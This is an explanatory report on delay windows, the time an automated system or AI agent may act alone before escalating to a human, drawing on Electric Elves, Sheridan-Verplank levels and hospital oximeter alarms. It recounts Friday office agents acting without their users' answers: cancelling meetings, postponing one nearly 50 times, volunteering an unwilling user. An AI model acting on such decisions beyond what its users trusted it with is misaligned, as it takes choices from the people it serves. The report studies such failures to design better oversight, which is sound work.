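# Time limits on acting alone: how long an AI may wait or work before it must call a human

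## What a delay window is and what it is made of

Many automated systems are allowed to handle a problem alone for a limited time before they must involve a person. For example, some bedside monitors that measure the oxygen in a hospital patient's blood wait fifteen seconds after a low reading before they sound an alarm. The nurse hears the alarm only if the reading stays low for that time.

Those fifteen seconds are a delay window, a bounded period in which a system may act, or hold back a call, without a human decision. Insulin pumps, cars, stock exchanges and AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision) have similar windows. A household thermostat also acts without a human decision, but it has no delay window because it never reaches a point where it must call a human. Escalation means passing a problem or a decision to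 a human who has authority over it, and the length of the window determines how late that may happen.

### The parts of a window

Suppose an AI agent looks after an online shop overnight. At 2:00 card payments start to fail. The agent has ten minutes to repair the fault. It may restart the payment software, but it may not touch customer records. At 2:10 payments are still failing, so the agent phones the engineer on call, who wakes up, logs in, works out what is wrong and has payments running again at 2:25. If nobody had responded by 2:30, the agent would have closed the checkout.

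The failing payments are the trigger, the event that starts the window. The clock usually starts at the same moment, though designers can separate the two. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines share control, describes an airliner whose engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the fire bell does not ring until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time, such as 25 seconds, after it reaches the take-off decision speed (the speed after which the crew commits to taking off). The fire is the trigger, but the clock starts when the aircraft reaches the decision speed. Under the 25-second rule, a fire that breaks out at that moment can therefore go unannounced for the full 25 seconds, while one that breaks out 20 seconds later can go unannounced for only five.

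The next part of a delay window is the set of actions the AI may take during it. The shop's agent may restart software but do nothing more drastic. An oxygen monitor may only keep measuring, whereas a car may have to steer through traffic. Two windows of the same length can therefore carry very different risks.

After the call at 2:10, the human takes another fifteen minutes to notice, understand and act on it. This is the response time, and it leaves customers unable to pay for 25 minutes in total, although the agent's own window lasted ten. Automation tends to lengthen response time. Kaber and Endsley reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) that operators often respond more slowly to a malfunction when they have been watching a process than when they have been running it. Operators who have been watching may also not know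 which correction is needed, and may have lost the manual skill to make it. A designer who measures response time on alert, practised staff will probably underestimate it.

Expiry is the moment the window ends, and the default on silence is what the system does if no human has responded by then: continue, stop, or go to a safe state. The shop's agent, for example, closes the checkout. In Inagaki's account, the collision-avoidance system in airliners can tell the pilots to climb but cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. The pilots should begin the climb within five seconds, and if they do nothing, the aircraft stays on its course.

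Silence is also hard to interpret. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies software agents that hand decisions to people and take them back. It points out that an agent that passes on a decision by email may not know whether the user read the message. A silent user may agree with the agent, be busy, or be asleep, so the default has to be tolerable in each case.

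Real arrangements often contain several of these periods. The shop's agent had ten minutes to work and then twenty to wait for the engineer, so the checkout could fail for half an hour before anything drastic happened. These are chained delays, which follow one another and add up to a long delay even though each is acceptable alone.

### Three kinds of window

Delay windows differ in when the human learns of the problem. The literature has no standard names for these types, so the three names below are this report's own.

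In a work-first window, the system works on the problem alone and must call a human if it hasn't solved the problem when the window ends. The oxygen monitor has this kind of window, and so does the shop's agent between 2:00 and 2:10.

In an ask-first window, the system first asks a human and may decide for itself if no answer comes in time. For example, an office agent might ask its user whether she will make a three o'clock meeting, and postpone it if she does not reply.

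In a hand-over window, the system has already called a human and must keep control safely until the human takes over or the window ends. For example, a car may signal its driver to take the wheel and keep steering in the meantime.

The distinction matters most when somebody proposes to change a window's length, because extra time can reduce or increase human control depending on the kind of window. In a work-first window, extra seconds mean the human learns of the problem later. In an ask-first window, they give the human a better chance to decide, and in a hand-over window, they give a distracted driver longer to look up and grasp the situation.

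### Too short and too long

A short work-first window produces many calls about problems that would have resolved themselves. These calls waste people's time, and when most calls need no action, people pay less attention to them. This decline in attention is called alarm fatigue, or approval fatigue when the calls are permission requests. Designers of control rooms met this problem decades ago. Inagaki notes that one lesson of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was that some alarms are better suppressed in certain circumstances.

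A long window lets harm grow unseen. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the fault. When the autopilot itself failed, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only shortly before it would have hit the ocean. The autopilot in effect had a work-first window with no end, and its competence made matters worse because each correction hid the evidence that would have alerted the crew.

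A delay window is usually measured in seconds, but it can also be measured by a count of actions or failures. A coding agent, for example, may have to call a person after a set number of blocked actions. Counting is useful for software agents because a faster model gets through more actions in a minute and so can break more in that time. But an agent stuck on a command that never finishes may never reach its count. A designer can set both a time limit and a count, and end the window when either is reached.

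### The limited veto: Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The idea of giving a human a fixed time to object goes back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach at the time, so the report described ten levels at which a human operator and a computer could divide the work. Later writers usually reproduce a condensed version, which runs roughly as follows.

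| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
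| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, without regard to the human |

Levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens when the human does not respond to a suggestion. The system does not act on the suggestion at level 5, but carries it out at level 6. Level 6 is therefore an ask-first window in which the default is to continue.

The wording of that level changed over the years. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes the original table, in which the computer chooses an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, Sheridan's simplified version, which Inagaki reprints, gave the human "a restricted time to veto". The original wording requires the designer to leave enough time, while the later wording limits the human's time, and neither specifies how long that time should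 be.

Johnson and colleagues raise several objections to the way engineers use the scale, and two bear directly on delay windows. The first is that the original title confined the table to "a single elemental decisive step", yet later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. An agent working alone for ten minutes may take hundreds of steps, and we can infer little about control over the rest from a right to veto one of them. The second is that a veto requires someone to be watching and to have a way of stopping the machine, but the table's list of functions includes no stop function. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

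Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the single dimension "mind-limiting". On a scale with one axis, more automation must mean less human control, but he argues that designers should seek high levels of both. A delay window can be an attempt to achieve both, if the machine does a lot within it and the human can reliably stop the machine.

The scale is still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted data-exploration software by the scale's ten levels and found only five of them in practice. One of the systems it covers proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline.

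### The limited silence: bounded deferral

Level 6 limits how long the human may take, while research on email and office interruptions deals with how long the machine may delay a notification. Under bounded deferral, if a notification arrives while a person is busy, the system holds it until the person is free or until a maximum delay they set in advance has passed.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, tested at Microsoft Research whether free moments come soon enough for this to work. They first used recordings of two colleagues at work, who had each marked the periods when an interruption would be disruptive. These periods lasted 21 seconds on average for the programme manager and 202 seconds for the software developer.

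A larger dataset came from 113 employees who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on which program they were using and whether a microphone picked up conversation. Over three working days, the logs recorded 4,803 busy spells averaging 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

The mean slightly understates how long an alert would wait. An alert that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long spell than in a short one, and the lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. Given that mean and standard deviation, the average wait is about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell but still short for an email.

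Finally, the researchers compared the arrival times of a week of email for two people with the log of when each was busy. With a maximum deferral of four minutes, alerts at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person, a maximum of a little over one minute would have kept all the messages classed as urgent out of busy periods. The researchers calculated these results from logs. Nobody in the study worked with deferred alerts, and the researchers did not measure whether any message would have arrived too late to be useful.

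How long should the maximum be? In a companion paper, Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the choice as a sum of costs. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy person, *f(t)* the loss from learning something *t* seconds late, and *g(t)* the probability that the person is still busy after *t* seconds. The expected cost of a maximum of *t* seconds is then

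W(t) = (c + f(t)) · g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) · (−g′(s)) ds

The first term covers the case where the person is still busy at the maximum delay, and so bears both the interruption and the full delay. The second covers the case where the person becomes free earlier, at time *s*, and bears only the delay up to then. The best policy is always to notify at once, wait until a particular time, or wait until the person is free, however long that takes.

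If busy people come free at a constant rate λ, one more second of waiting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than λ times *c*, the cost of an interruption. For example, if an interruption costs one dollar and busy spells last 43 seconds on average, waiting is worthwhile until delay starts to cost more than about 2.3 cents a second.

For a constant rate, Achlioptas and Horvitz also show when a maximum delay is useful. It helps if the loss from delay grows slowly at first and then sharply around some point, and the alert should come before that point. If the loss never grows steeply, the system can wait for a free moment.

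The reasoning about busy people also applies to problems that may clear up on their own. If *g(t)* is the probability that a patient's oxygen reading is still low after *t* seconds, the same formula gives the expected cost of delaying the alarm. The inputs are harder to estimate, however. Office workers could say what they would pay to avoid an interruption, but few people could draw the curve *f(t)* for a patient short of oxygen, and an error about where it turns steep matters far more for the patient. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, so it leaves out alarm fatigue, in which each needless call makes the next one less likely to get a response.

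Holding back notifications has a drawback too, even in an office. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) followed people who turned off their email notifications for a week. Some opened their email less often, but others opened it more often. While notifications were on, only about a quarter of them had led to an immediate switch to the email program. Participants knew that the alerts distracted them but still valued them highly as a way of knowing what had come in.

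## Electric Elves: office agents that asked, waited and then decided

In June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began running a system of office agents called Electric Elves around the clock in their own research group. Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which dealt with the other members' agents on its user's behalf. It could order lunch, volunteer its user to speak at the weekly research meeting and reschedule a meeting that its user was about to miss.

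*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how the agent Friday handled meetings. Friday tracked its user through calendar entries, computer activity and a GPS device. If the user was too far away to arrive in time, Friday sent a message to their phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. If the user did not answer, Friday decided. This is an ask-first window, triggered by the user's likely absence, with the agent's own choice as the default.

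### A five-minute limit and four mistakes

The first version learned how to decide from its users. *DON'T CANCEL MY BARCELONA TRIP* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) explains that each Friday agent built two decision trees, which reach a prediction through a branching series of tests on recorded facts. One tree predicted what the user would want done about a meeting, using eleven facts such as its time, the number of people attending and the user's location. The other used twelve facts to predict whether the user would want to be consulted. Five people tried the agents for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it act alone. The other user's agent kept making errors and got no autonomy. The first result is based on 20 decisions and the second on 10.

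When the second tree predicted that the user wanted to be consulted, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday took the action the first tree recommended. Performance improved, but Scerri and colleagues list four "dramatic failures" that occurred once the system was in continuous use.

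| What a Friday did | Reported cause | Role of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It had generalised too far from its training examples | None reported |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | It had to choose when time ran out, and chose wrongly | Forced the choice |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to others | None reported |
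| Volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give | It had generalised too far from a few examples | Forced the choice |

The design of the time limit thus led to two of the four mistakes. Friday asked only when it had learned that the user wanted to make this kind of decision. After five minutes without an answer, it decided anyway. It used a decision tree that the user had not trusted with that choice, and the lack of an answer was no evidence of whether the tree was right.

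Five minutes was also too short for many of the questions. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes when the question appeared on the user's office computer, an hour when it went to a handheld computer, and two days when it was about giving a presentation. If answers arrive at a constant rate, as their model assumes, about 63 per cent of users at their desks would reply within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of those on a handheld would. Friday nominally asked users before volunteering them for a presentation, but fewer than one in 500 would reply in time.

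The meeting that moved almost 50 times is a case of chained delays. Each postponement was five minutes long, a figure unrelated to the time limit. One such delay is a small favour to a late colleague, but nearly 50 add up to about four hours. The agent applied its learned rule to each postponement separately, so it never compared them with one long postponement at the start.

### Strategies for passing control back and forth

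Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan the whole sequence in advance: who may decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't. They call this plan a transfer-of-control strategy and write it as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and a number in brackets sets the time limit. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself if the human hasn't answered. The version of Friday with the time limit followed H(5)A whenever it asked, and the earlier version followed plain H.

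A third letter, D, stands for an action that delays the deadline. For Friday this usually meant postponing the meeting. Each D is judged by how far it moves the deadline and how much it inconveniences everyone else. In the strategy H(5)DH(10)A, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting after five minutes of silence, gives the user ten more minutes and then decides. The notation also covers strategies in which the agent works first. In ADH, the agent tries to decide by itself, delays the deadline if it can't, and then passes the decision to the human.

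To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each one, meaning its average result over everything that might happen:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time *t* by whoever has control then. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, accounting for the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. W(t) is the loss from leaving the matter undecided until *t*, such as the time people spend waiting in the meeting room. The integral multiplies the net value of a decision at each moment by its likelihood and adds up the results.

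For H(T)A, where the agent waits *T* minutes, the formula splits in two. Let qH and qA be the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, p(t) the density of the human's answer, and S(T) the probability that no answer has come by *T*. Then

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · (qH − W(t)) dt + S(T) · (qA − W(T))

The first part covers cases where the human answers in time. In the second, the human doesn't answer, so the team suffers the full harm of waiting and still gets only the agent's decision.

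A postponement changes the waiting cost. Suppose the agent postpones at time *d*, moving the deadline by *v* minutes at a cost of *k*. If the decision then comes at a later time *t*, the total cost is

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + k

The team has already incurred W(d). The term in square brackets is the cost of waiting from then on, which builds up as if the clock had gone back by *v* minutes.

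### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues note that one can find the best moment to take control back by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. For H(T)A the derivative is

EU′(T) = S(T) · [h(T) · (qH − qA) − W′(T)]

where h(T) = p(T)/S(T) is the rate at which an answer arrives, given that none has come so far. The agent should therefore keep waiting while

h(T) · (qH − qA) > W′(T)

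The left side is the benefit of waiting one more minute, which is the chance that the human answers in that minute multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be. The right side is the harm caused by that minute's delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average response time is five minutes. The human's decision is worth 10 units more than the agent's, and waiting *t* minutes reduces the value of either decision by 0.1t² units. After T minutes, waiting one more minute gains an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and loses 0.2T units. These are equal at T = 10, so the agent should stop waiting after 10 minutes. The human will have answered by then about 86 per cent of the time.

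With these numbers, a ten-minute limit is worth 5.7 units more than acting at once. A five-minute limit is worth 5.0 units more, the same as waiting forever. Setting the limit at the average response time of five minutes therefore gains nothing here over having no limit.

If the same question goes to a handheld computer, where the average response takes an hour, the best limit falls to about 50 seconds. This rule gives slow responders less time because each minute spent waiting for them is less worthwhile. A long window makes sense only if delay also does little harm, as is often the case with an invitation to give a presentation, which can stay open for days.

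The best waiting time depends on how the cost of waiting grows, as well as on how large it is. Suppose that answers arrive at a constant rate and that the cost of waiting grows by the same amount every minute. Neither side of the inequality then changes with time, so the agent should wait forever if another minute is worthwhile now and act at once if it is not. If the two sides are equal, every waiting time is equally good. A finite wait longer than zero is therefore never the single best choice. Scerri and colleagues similarly conclude from their own analysis that once a decision has been given to the user, the agent should leave it there indefinitely if the response rate is constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate.

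A finite limit therefore needs a reason, which could be a cost that accelerates, as in the illustration, or a response rate that falls as the silence goes on. The response rate is likely to fall whenever the agent doesn't know where the user is. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at their desk, answering at a rate of 0.2 a minute, or away and not going to answer. Each silent minute makes it more likely that they are away. With a quality gap of 10 and a steady cost of half a unit a minute, the agent should stop waiting after about five and a half minutes.

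The same method gives the value of postponing. In the original illustration, the agent would act on its own after ten minutes. Suppose it instead pushes the deadline back five minutes at that point. Waiting then loses one unit a minute rather than two, so the agent can reasonably wait until minute fifteen. The extra time is worth about 1.8 units, and the agent should postpone if the delay burdens other people by less than that.

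Scerri and colleagues prove three further general results about when each strategy is best. A strategy should end with the agent taking control back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the gap in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. A postponement is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. In their worked model, postponing is most useful when the user is moderately likely to respond, because a user who is very likely to answer will probably do so soon anyway, and one who is very unlikely to answer won't use the extra time. Finally, for any number of postponements, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best, so an agent has to choose a strategy to suit the circumstances.

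### How the second version of Friday chose

The researchers built this choice into Friday as a Markov decision process. This model lists the states a situation can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards or penalties along the way. An algorithm then works out which action in each state has the best expected total of rewards and penalties. The result is a policy, in effect a large table that lists the action the agent should take in each state.

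For a meeting, the state included who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was and how much time remained before the start. Each meeting had 2,800 states. Friday could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or tell the others whether its user was coming. In the model, postponing moved the clock back and carried a penalty that depended on the number of people attending and the length of the delay. The penalty became infinite at the fourth postponement, so Friday could no longer postpone a meeting 50 times.

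Chalupsky and colleagues give an example policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. It keeps waiting at the starting time, and if the user is still missing five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes. The user has ten minutes to answer, and if they don't, the meeting is delayed but not cancelled.

Users could also overrule the calculation. Some forbade their agents to move meetings into the lunch hour. Others required Friday to ask in particular situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would always answer. The algorithm put such prohibitions ahead of expected utility, and Scerri and colleagues proved that the resulting policy would never break them if any policy could avoid it. The proof covers the agent's behavior in the model, so in practice the guarantee also depends on Friday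 having its user's correct location.

The researchers also compared simple strategies using estimated values for their own office. The table gives each strategy's expected utility in three situations. Only comparisons within a row matter.

| Situation | Act at once (A) | Ask and wait forever (H) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, postpone, then act (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
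| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking first is clearly worthwhile when the user is in the office, but it gains nothing when the user is away and the meeting is large. The enormous losses from waiting forever should not be taken literally, because they come from assuming that the harm from waiting rises exponentially. Scerri and colleagues say they chose an exponential because it made the mathematics cleaner. A gentler curve would still penalise endless waiting, but it could change close decisions, such as whether to postpone.

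Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. For most users, about half of meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. After the new version replaced the decision trees, none of the four earlier mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results are encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. Some users also adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

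The researchers ran simulations to test whether the idea applied beyond this office. They generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with random response rates and decision quality. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent did best to give that decision-maker a short time to respond and then act. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful between these two extremes.

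As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose in the meeting model, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. It had little reason to ask when the penalty was low, because its own mistakes did little harm, and it could not risk a slow reply when the penalty was very high. An agent may therefore ask rarely because it is confident in its own decisions or because waiting for a reply would do too much harm.

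The agents also ran auctions to choose a speaker for the research meeting. The stakes and the pattern of bids hardly changed from week to week, so the researchers replaced the Markov model with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. In tests on the logs of three auctions, the simple version closed the bidding within hours of the time the full model had chosen. A fixed rule can work well if the situations it covers are alike, but the original five-minute limit had covered questions whose average response times ranged from minutes to days.

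### The mirror rule for a work-first window

In a work-first window the agent is deciding when to call, rather than when to stop waiting for an answer. The rule that Achlioptas and Horvitz give for office notifications carries over, with the problem clearing up, or the agent fixing it, in place of a busy person becoming free. The agent should hold the call while

(rate of self-resolution) × (cost of a needless call) > rate at which harm accrues

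In another invented example, a fault has a 10 per cent chance of clearing in any given minute, and a needless call does 10 units of harm. Waiting a minute therefore avoids one unit of that harm on average. If waiting *t* minutes does 0.1t² units of harm in total, the agent should call after five minutes.

An earlier system for email used almost the same comparison. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) note that people check their email now and then without prompting, so an alert helps only by getting a message seen sooner. If delay costs a steady amount per minute, the benefit of an alert is that amount multiplied by the expected number of minutes until the user would have looked anyway. The system should send the alert when this benefit exceeds the cost of the interruption. For example, if delay costs two cents a minute and the user will probably look in half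 an hour, the system should send an alert only if the interruption costs less than 60 cents.

Response time complicates the mirror rule. If a human needs several minutes to act on a call, calling a minute later usually delays the repair by a minute. The agent should therefore consider how fast harm will be growing when the human acts, and the chance that the fault clears before then. If the human in the last illustration takes four minutes to respond, the best time to call moves from five minutes to about three and a half.

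### What the two rules take for granted

Both rules need numbers that an agent may not have. The ask-first rule depends mainly on the response rate and the gap between the human's decision and the agent's own. Electric Elves could estimate the response rate because the agents tracked where people were and had months of experience with the same few users. But the estimates applied to one question at a time, and Scerri and colleagues point out that a person who is passed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. More recent models, such as the one in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), have several agents sharing one person's limited attention.

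The quality gap is harder to estimate because the agent has to judge how good its own decision is. In the ten-minute illustration, an agent that put the gap at 4 units instead of 10 would wait only four minutes. The error is most dangerous when the agent is confidently wrong, because it then cuts the human's time short when the human would have corrected it. This can happen when decision trees generalise too far, as in the earlier example. Scerri and colleagues also assume that a user who answers is right. A hurried or poorly informed answer would narrow the gap and make waiting less valuable.

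The mirror rule depends in the same way on how fast problems clear up and how fast harm grows. An agent that overestimates its chance of fixing a fault will call too late. The rule also assumes a problem that seems to have cleared up really has. That assumption was false when the Boeing 747's autopilot masked the plane's failing engine.

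## Hospital oxygen monitors: fifteen seconds before the alarm sounds

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Most patients have readings in the mid to high nineties. Hospitals set a lower limit, commonly 90 per cent, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the reading falls below it. Newborns on extra oxygen also have an upper limit, because too much oxygen can harm them.

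Many readings drop below the limit for only a few seconds. Some are false, as when a patient moves the hand wearing the sensor. Others are real but end without help. In obstructive sleep apnoea, for example, a sleeper's airway closes and the oxygen level falls until the brain rouses the sleeper enough to reopen the airway.

*Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* (McClure and colleagues, 2016) reports 3,263,590 alarms in one year in the newborn intensive care unit at the University of Virginia, or about six a minute. High or low oxygen readings caused 79 per cent of them, and 55 per cent of these oxygen alarms lasted less than fifteen seconds.

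Few such alarms need action. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) watched the shared rooms of the Mayo Clinic's newborn unit for an hour and recorded 179 lower-priority oxygen alarms (*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*). Of these, 131 stopped by themselves, and only three of those had needed staff to intervene. Staff silenced the other 48 by hand, and half of those needed intervention.

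*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) cites earlier research linking exposure to needless alarms with slower responses. Before the Mayo unit changed its settings, 37 per cent of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen alarm fatigue delay the response to an urgent situation, and 9 per cent said they had seen it harm a patient. These figures are based on staff recollections, not investigated cases. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) describes a children's unit where nurses ignored monitors, moved the limits to extreme values or switched the alarms off.

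Delaying the alarm removes many of these calls. The delay is a work-first window, so the mirror rule of weighing needless calls against late ones applies to its length.

### How the delays add up

The alarm's set delay is only part of the time between a fall in oxygen and a nurse's arrival. The reading already lags before that delay starts, because an oximeter displays an average of its last few seconds of measurements to smooth out noise. If saturation falls steadily, a simple average lags by half its window, so a sixteen-second average runs eight seconds behind. The Mayo unit originally used a ten-second average followed by a ten-second delay, so in a steady fall the alarm would sound about fifteen seconds after the true value crossed the limit.

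After the set delay, the relay carries the alarm from the bedside to people elsewhere. *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring* (McGrath, Perreard and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New England, where each step happens only if the reading is still too low.

| What happens | Further delay | Time since the reading crossed the limit |
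|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm sounds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Nurse's pager goes off | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Several team members' pagers go off | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Team pagers go off again | 3 minutes | 4½ minutes |

These delays occur one after another, so they add up. An eight-second average would add about four seconds at the start, and response time adds more. Thirty seconds can be a long time for some patients. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* (Curry and Jungquist, 2014) reports that saturation in a patient with severe sleep apnoea can fall by more than 1.5 percentage points a second. At that rate, it drops more than 22 points in the first fifteen seconds.

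Some hospitals escalate alerts when nobody responds. In *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, a trial by Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), alerts went first to the phone of the patient's own nurse, then to other nurses on the floor if that nurse did not deal with them, and then to the unit manager. A second nurse is a useful safeguard, but the time allowed for the first one to respond adds to the delay.

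The relay can also fail. Harsha, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges With Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring and Wireless Clinician Notification Systems*, reviewed a Canadian trial that, like Dartmouth, used fifteen seconds at the bedside and fifteen more for the pager. Some monitors lost their wireless connection to the central station, especially in rooms far from it. While the connection is down, a nurse out of earshot gets no alert, even after the thirty seconds have passed. The researchers counted technical faults rather than injuries, so they did not estimate the harm.

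The fifteen-second delay starts only when the reading falls below the alarm limit, so adjusting the delay won't help if the reading stays above it. Lowering the limit makes the delay start later. If a patient's saturation falls by one point a minute, moving the limit from 90 to 80 per cent postpones the start by ten minutes. Extra oxygen can also postpone it, because it keeps the reading high while breathing weakens. In Curry and Jungquist's simulated values, the saturation of a patient breathing 30 per cent oxygen still reads 95 per cent when carbon dioxide has reached a level that causes stupor. *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen* (2026) likewise finds good evidence that extra oxygen delays the oximeter's warning.

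### Averaging compared with waiting

A hospital can reduce brief alarms by averaging readings over a longer period or by delaying the alarm. McClure and colleagues compared these methods in ten very small newborns. They set the monitors to a two-second average for 24 hours, then used the recordings to estimate how many alarms other settings would have produced.

Lengthening the averaging time from two seconds to sixteen would have cut the number of alarms by 53 per cent, but the remaining alarms would have lasted 2.15 times as long. Total alarm time would therefore have stayed about the same, since 0.47 × 2.15 is roughly 1. Keeping the two-second averaging time and adding a fifteen-second delay would have cut the number of alarms by 67 per cent.

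Averaging stretches events. Suppose a baby's saturation is 94 per cent and the alarm limit is 88. The saturation drops to 74 for six seconds, recovers, and drops to 74 for another six seconds, starting sixteen seconds after the first dip began. A sixteen-second average turns these two short, deep dips into one long, shallow one that never goes below 86.5 but stays under the limit continuously for about 28 seconds. If the monitor has a fifteen-second delay, the averaged reading still sets off the alarm, although neither dip lasted long enough to do so by itself.

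A monitor's averaging time can greatly change the number of oxygen dips it records. *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates* gives figures for healthy newborns in their first five days. With readings averaged over two to four seconds, the highest rate was 47 dips an hour below 90 per cent oxygen saturation. With a ten-second average, it would have been about 16. A doctor who uses the number of dips to decide on treatment could reach a different decision because of this setting.

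A good reason to prefer a delay is that it leaves the recorded signal intact and changes only the timing of the alarm. However, McClure and colleagues' figure of 67 per cent is an estimate from ten babies, and they did not test whether nurses responded better.

### Limits and delays together

Larger studies have also replayed stored readings under different settings. Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, used 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table shows some of their projections for the number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

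| Delay | Limit 81% | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

If a monitor's alarm limit is 89 per cent and its delay is 20 seconds, doubling the delay removes 39 per cent of alarms, while lowering the limit by four points removes 83 per cent.

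McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in over 150,000 hours of Dartmouth data. Lowering the limit from 88 to 80 per cent cut oxygen alarms by 88 per cent, and a fifteen-second delay then removed 71 per cent of the rest. Together the changes cut the rate from 74.1 alarms per day of monitoring to 2.5, mostly because of the lower limit.

They also estimated how many oxygen and pulse alarms one nurse would hear in a twelve-hour shift. With tight limits and no delay, the nurse would hear about 789 alarms from nearby patients. With Dartmouth's wide limits and a fifteen-second delay, the nurse would hear about ten and receive two pages. McGrath consults for Masimo, the company that makes the monitors, and a consulting agreement between Masimo and the hospital partly funded the work.

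Lansdowne and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, did the same for 962 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, combining four limits with delays of 10 to 60 seconds. Moving from a limit of 90 per cent and a 15-second delay to 88 per cent and 25 seconds cut alarms by 62 per cent. At the original setting, 70.7 per cent of alarms were for dips that ended within a minute of starting, compared with 8.5 per cent at a limit of 84 per cent and a 45-second delay. Part of that fall is automatic, because with a 45-second delay only dips lasting between 45 and 60 seconds can set off an alarm and still end within a minute.

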